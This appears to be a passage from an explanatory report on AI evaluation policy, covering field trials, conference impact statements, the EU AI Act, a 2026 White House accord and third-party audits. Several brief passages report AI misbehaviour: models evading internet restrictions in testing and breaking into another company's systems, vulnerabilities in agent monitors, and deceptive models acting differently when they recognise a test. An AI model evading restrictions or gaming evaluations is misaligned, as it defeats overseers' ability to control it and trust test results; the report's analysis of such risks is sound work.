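The applications did different tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The trip planner and the television guide seemed riskier in use than in the model tests, while the meal planner seemed much safer. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed mistakes that annotators noticed, or that the scripted prompts were unlike real requests. One prompt for the meal planner asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", and there were only eight prompts for that application.

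Field testers can miss problems. They gave the television guide the lowest possible risk score for revealing spoilers, although annotators found that it sometimes broke its rules. Some of those cases may have involved withholding harmless information, but a person who has not seen a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler. Annotators also had trouble judging whether an application had broken a rule. In their first round, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times.

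ARIA tests whole applications, whereas red-teamers of generative AI tend to attack only the model, according to SEI (2026), a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University. SEI also reports that red-teamers' results have little connection to harm in the world. ARIA's pilot only partly solves this second problem. Field testers had to state how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but the pilot did not check whether they cooked it or had an allergic reaction. The pilot is therefore closer to an interaction study than to a measurement of outcomes. In its *ARIA Program Overview*, NIST also rules out using the programme for oversight or certification.

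Outsiders can learn from a completed test only if they can read the results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a separate ARIA red-teaming exercise found 139 new ways to make leading AI systems misbehave. Political pressure reportedly kept NIST from publishing the study, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

### Cost, delay and models that change

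System-level testing can be slow and expensive. Participants in the biology trial spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and the researchers paid them by the hour. The final results of the mammography trial appeared almost five years after the first woman joined it, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to emerge.

Rare events make this worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual level of significance, researchers need about

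$$n \approx 7.8 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people in each group. If AI really does reduce interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to show it, or more than ten times as many as MASAI had. For something as rare as a successful biological attack, no trial is possible, and researchers have to measure steps on the way to the harm.

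Developers may also replace a model before a trial ends. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the biology trial was running, and the researchers added both. Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

Researchers can use cheaper tests and check them against experiments with people. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* argues that once an experiment has linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, researchers can test new models for that behaviour automatically. Checking against experiments is essential because the simulated patients in the British medical assistant trial did much better than the real participants. Researchers also have to repeat the check occasionally, because a link that held for one generation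 of models may not hold for the next.

Another reply is to release a system in stages. A vendor could give an update to a few randomly chosen customers, compare their shortlists with everyone else's, and extend the update only if no problem appears. Because the trial is part of an ordinary release, it adds little delay. It is more likely to catch common failures than rare ones. Even after 3,000 applications without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%.

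Neither reply gives outsiders access. ARIA depended on organisations that volunteered their applications, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer. Requiring companies to hire auditors could help, as long as the auditors can see the system in use and not only the model.

Full trials make most sense where a mistake can do serious harm and many people face the same system, as in cancer screening. A tool that suggests recipes probably doesn't need one. Hiring is serious enough, but a single employer rarely has enough applicants. By the formula above, showing that a tool lowers qualified women's chances of an interview from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 qualified women in each group, and somewhat more in practice, because applicants for the same job affect one another's chances. A small employer might need decades to collect that many, but a vendor with a thousand customers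 would need only two or three from each.

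## What conferences, governments and auditors can require

A vendor with a thousand customers could run a proper trial of its hiring tool at little cost to each of them, but it has little reason to look for faults that harm only rejected applicants. One company employee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often go ahead only if they help the business or the law requires them. Conferences can demand evidence before they publish a paper, and governments can demand it before a company sells a product. An outside auditor can demand it only if a law or a contract gives it the right.

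### A paragraph about society

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. Authors could satisfy this requirement without measuring anything. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a team of ethics experts to examine.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and ranged from just "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, which the organisers allowed for very theoretical or general work. The figure could be anywhere from 7% to 11%, depending on how one counts the statements that were hard to classify.

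| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Authors therefore wrote more when they had a use in mind. Even among those working on theory, three quarters wrote something, although the organisers had told them they didn't have to. Some authors investigated possible harms thoroughly, and privacy and fairness came up often.

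The statements leaned towards good news, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This measure is crude, because an author who denies any negative effects uses the same word as one who warns of them. But Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors have an incentive to play down the harms of work they are trying to publish.

The rule clearly changed what authors wrote. Almost none of the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read, all from 2019 or earlier, mentioned possible negative effects. In 2020, about 90% of NeurIPS papers had at least a few sentences on consequences. The samples differ, and some of those sentences mentioned only positive consequences, but the rule probably explains most of such a large difference.

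It is unclear whether the NeurIPS impact statement requirement changed the research itself. In Silva and Oduro's count, the share of papers mainly about ethics changed little after 2020. The requirement could still have affected individual projects, but NeurIPS asked only for a discussion, and researchers have usually finished their experiments by the time they write one.

### When authors can answer "not applicable"

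In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist, after authors told them they wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?"

The current checklist has 16 items, and authors answer each with yes, no or N/A. Under the guidelines, N/A on the broader impacts item means that the work has no societal impact, and authors who choose it should explain why.

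There is a good case for allowing this answer. Somebody who proves a theorem about optimization may have nothing useful to say about society, and forcing them to comment produces filler that reviewers learn to skip. The guidelines give a sensible example. A paper on a better image generator should mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic method for training neural networks need not mention that it would also speed up the training of image generators.

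A weakness of checklists is that authors can answer N/A on societal impact even when their own paper suggests otherwise. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2026) says in its introduction that predicting extreme events accurately is critical for applications including climate, rogue ocean waves and financial markets. Its checklist answer is N/A, explained as "There is no societal impact of the work performed."

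Thiel and colleagues tested their method on simplified simulations, and better predictions of extreme events would probably do good. But under the guidelines, authors should also consider what happens if people use a technology as intended and it gives a wrong answer. An engineer who relied on a model that underestimated extreme waves might build a sea wall too low. This paper shows that an answer which restates the definition of N/A can be published, but not how often authors answer this way.

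An answer of N/A on the checklist can mean either that an author knows of no direct path from the work to harm, or that the work has no societal impact. The first claim is often true of a learning algorithm, and an author is well placed to make it. The second is a prediction about everything other people will do with the work. If the checklist offered the first claim as a separate answer, researchers doing foundational work could answer honestly without overstating their case.

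Other conferences have the same problem. ACL Rolling Review makes a similar allowance for foundational work. ICML began requiring an impact statement in 2024, but its instructions supplied a sentence that authors could copy if they saw nothing in particular to discuss.

None of the 16 items on the NeurIPS paper checklist calls for a disaggregated evaluation. A new item could follow the model of the one on statistical significance, where authors say whether they report error bars and state which source of variation the bars capture, or answer N/A if the paper has no experiments. Under the new item, authors who test a model on data about people could report its errors by group or explain why the data do not allow this. Reviewers could check the answer against a table.

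That would still be a model-level evaluation. A conference could hardly require more from most authors, because 61% of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had only academic authors, few of whom could have followed applicants through an employer's hiring process. Requiring evidence from systems in use would favour the companies that own them.

### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

Governments can set rules for the people who sell and use AI systems. The EU's law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act*, a summary by the European Parliament's research service. This division resembles the distinction between testing a system and testing a model.

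An amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, gives the date from which the EU's AI Office can enforce the rules for models.

| Who has the duties | Main evaluation duties | Date |
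|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model and its tests; for the most capable models, also assess serious risks, try to make the model misbehave, and report incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and migration | Manage risks throughout the system's life, check data for bias, make human oversight possible, and monitor the system after sale | 2 December 2027 |
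| Providers of high-risk systems built into regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |

A developer can carry out most of the duties in the first row without knowing who will use the model. The duties in the other rows depend on the system's intended purpose. The vendor of a résumé screener has to consider who might suffer if the tool is wrong, whether recruiters will be able to notice and override its mistakes, and what happens after the sale. Employers that use the tool also have duties, such as assigning oversight to competent people. A hazard analysis covers some of the same questions, so these duties are much closer to system-level evaluation.

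The law does not require a vendor to follow up rejected applicants, so a vendor might meet its duty to monitor by collecting complaints and error logs, which contain little about the people a filter screened out. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the vendor assesses its own compliance. Whether the law leads to measurements of outcomes will depend on what standards bodies and regulators accept as sufficient.

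Privacy law can make it risky to collect the data on group membership needed to compare groups. Amendments to the EU AI Act reduce this obstacle by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A vendor should now find it easier to check lawfully whether its filter removes disabled applicants at a higher rate than others.

Mills notes that an employer can also take on a vendor's duties if it substantially modifies somebody else's AI system or turns it to a high-risk use. A small firm that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants could take on these duties without realising it. In principle, this fills a gap in the division of labour by making somebody responsible for the whole system, but the responsibility may fall to the company least able to do the testing.

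Nobody can yet say whether the high-risk rules change behaviour, since a hiring vendor has until December 2027 to comply.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American public law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already gives agencies the authority to require continuing evaluation in place of static benchmarks. An agency that buys a program to help decide benefit claims could, for example, require the supplier to report the number of wrongful refusals every quarter. Such a requirement would apply directly to the system in use, because the agency runs it, but agencies may not use their authority to impose one.

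### The American accord

The newest commitments from AI developers have no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that it sets out for each company:

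- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other computers;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

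The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it refers only vaguely to future laws and that Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates. They will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The list of companies now includes SpaceX, which owns xAI. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

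The company will write the minimum standards it is audited against, and an auditor hired on December 31 could start work a month before those standards exist.

The accord covers the developer's staff, procedures and board as well as the model, so it comes closer than a list of test questions to what safety engineers mean by a system. But the system it covers is the developer's own organisation. The four layers concern dangerous capabilities and loss of control, not fairness, and an auditor could approve all of them without learning anything about a hiring tool that runs on the company's model.

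### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An audit is useful only if somebody acts on the result. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies act on evaluations of their models. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

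Most of these contained nothing a company could fix. The researchers kept 211 findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They then searched for a specific response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if it was proportionate to the risk and the company had publicly announced it and linked it to the finding.

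No such response was found for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies probably acted on more than 14% of the findings, perhaps far more, because the 86% counted as no response would include any problems that developers fixed quietly or without crediting the outsider. But outsiders cannot tell a quiet repair from no repair, and a customer deciding whether to keep using a model needs to know whether the problem was fixed.

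Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The accord's fourth layer provides for some of this, since the board committee must make sure that the company fixes what the auditor finds, but the company itself judges whether it has done so.

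*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations evaluate models for different developers, and in some cases a developer funds the organisation that helps evaluate its models. This need not make the results worthless, since financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but those auditors work under legal duties and professional standards that AI evaluators mostly lack.

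### Access and evidence

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

Evaluators can find more when they have more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for placing independent evaluators inside companies, with access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026. It examined the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outsiders testing a model through its public interface could hardly have found them. They would also have missed an incident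 at OpenAI in which models got around internet restrictions during internal testing and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access to an AI system from evidence about it. An auditor might be able to read a hiring tool's code, run its model and search every log. But if nobody recorded whether the rejected applicants were qualified, the auditor still could not calculate how many qualified applicants the tool turned away.

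Auditors also need a method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor of loss-of-control risk has no equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts, and may have to rely on judgement.

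A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, warns that a deceptive model that can do this could seem harmless during an evaluation and act differently in use. It wants evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, so giving them more access is part of the remedy for this problem.

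*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests of dangerous abilities establish only a lower bound on what a system can do, since a more skilful attacker might succeed where the evaluators failed. If an auditor reports finding nothing, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on how much effort and skill went into the tests.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading any safety evaluation like a laboratory experiment, asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For instance, if a model gives matched résumés equal scores, that supports a claim about the model but not about who gets interviews.

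### Boilerplate, burdens and friendly tests

Rules of this kind can produce paperwork instead of evidence, as the impact statements show. When a rule requires text that nobody verifies, the easiest way to comply is to write something vague. Ashurst and colleagues recommend better incentives, clearer expectations and more openness about how reviewers use the statements. A rule that requires a number, such as the rejection rate for each group, and the method used to calculate it is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, though a company can still choose a flattering number.

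Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the EU AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 amendments largely cosmetic, because they mainly gave more time to comply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

At the higher figure, a vendor with a thousand customers would pay about €40 per customer, a small price for checking a tool that determines who gets interviews. An employer that builds its own screening tool would bear the whole cost, so the objection is much stronger for small developers than for large vendors. Small firms may respond by buying from large ones, which could improve the testing but would also lead more employers to use the same model and reject the same people.

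Companies may also pick tests that they expect to pass. A vendor that chooses its own fairness metric and assesses its own compliance can easily do this, and an auditor who hopes for another contract may not object. Hiding the questions is a partial remedy, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it never sees. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make results on private benchmarks more trustworthy. But secrecy does not improve a benchmark's construct validity, and it leaves fewer people able to notice when the benchmark measures the wrong property.

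Independent researchers could test products without an invitation, but they take a legal risk. An auditor who sends matched fictitious applications through a hiring platform may break its terms of service. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, says the risks to researchers include claims over copyright, breach of contract and getting around technical controls. Several respondents to its consultation proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would protect research into AI risks from such claims.

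A safe harbour would place almost no burden on small developers, because it requires no paperwork from them. It would make outside audits like those of job advertising easier, and the company would not get to choose the test. Researchers could discover that a tool scores two groups differently but not who was hired, because they still would not have access to the employer's records. Opening those records could compromise the privacy of the applicants an audit is supposed to protect.

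*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way to report the context of an evaluation alongside its result. Knowing the terms on which METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, for example, helps readers decide how much weight to give METR's conclusion. If every evaluator reported such facts in the same template, readers could compare audits and easily see what was left out.

A template can turn into boilerplate. It would be most useful if it also required developers to state whether they had fixed the problem, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, and gave evaluators space to report whether a second test confirmed the fix. Casper and colleagues' 154 findings without a public response would then at least have an explanation that others could check.
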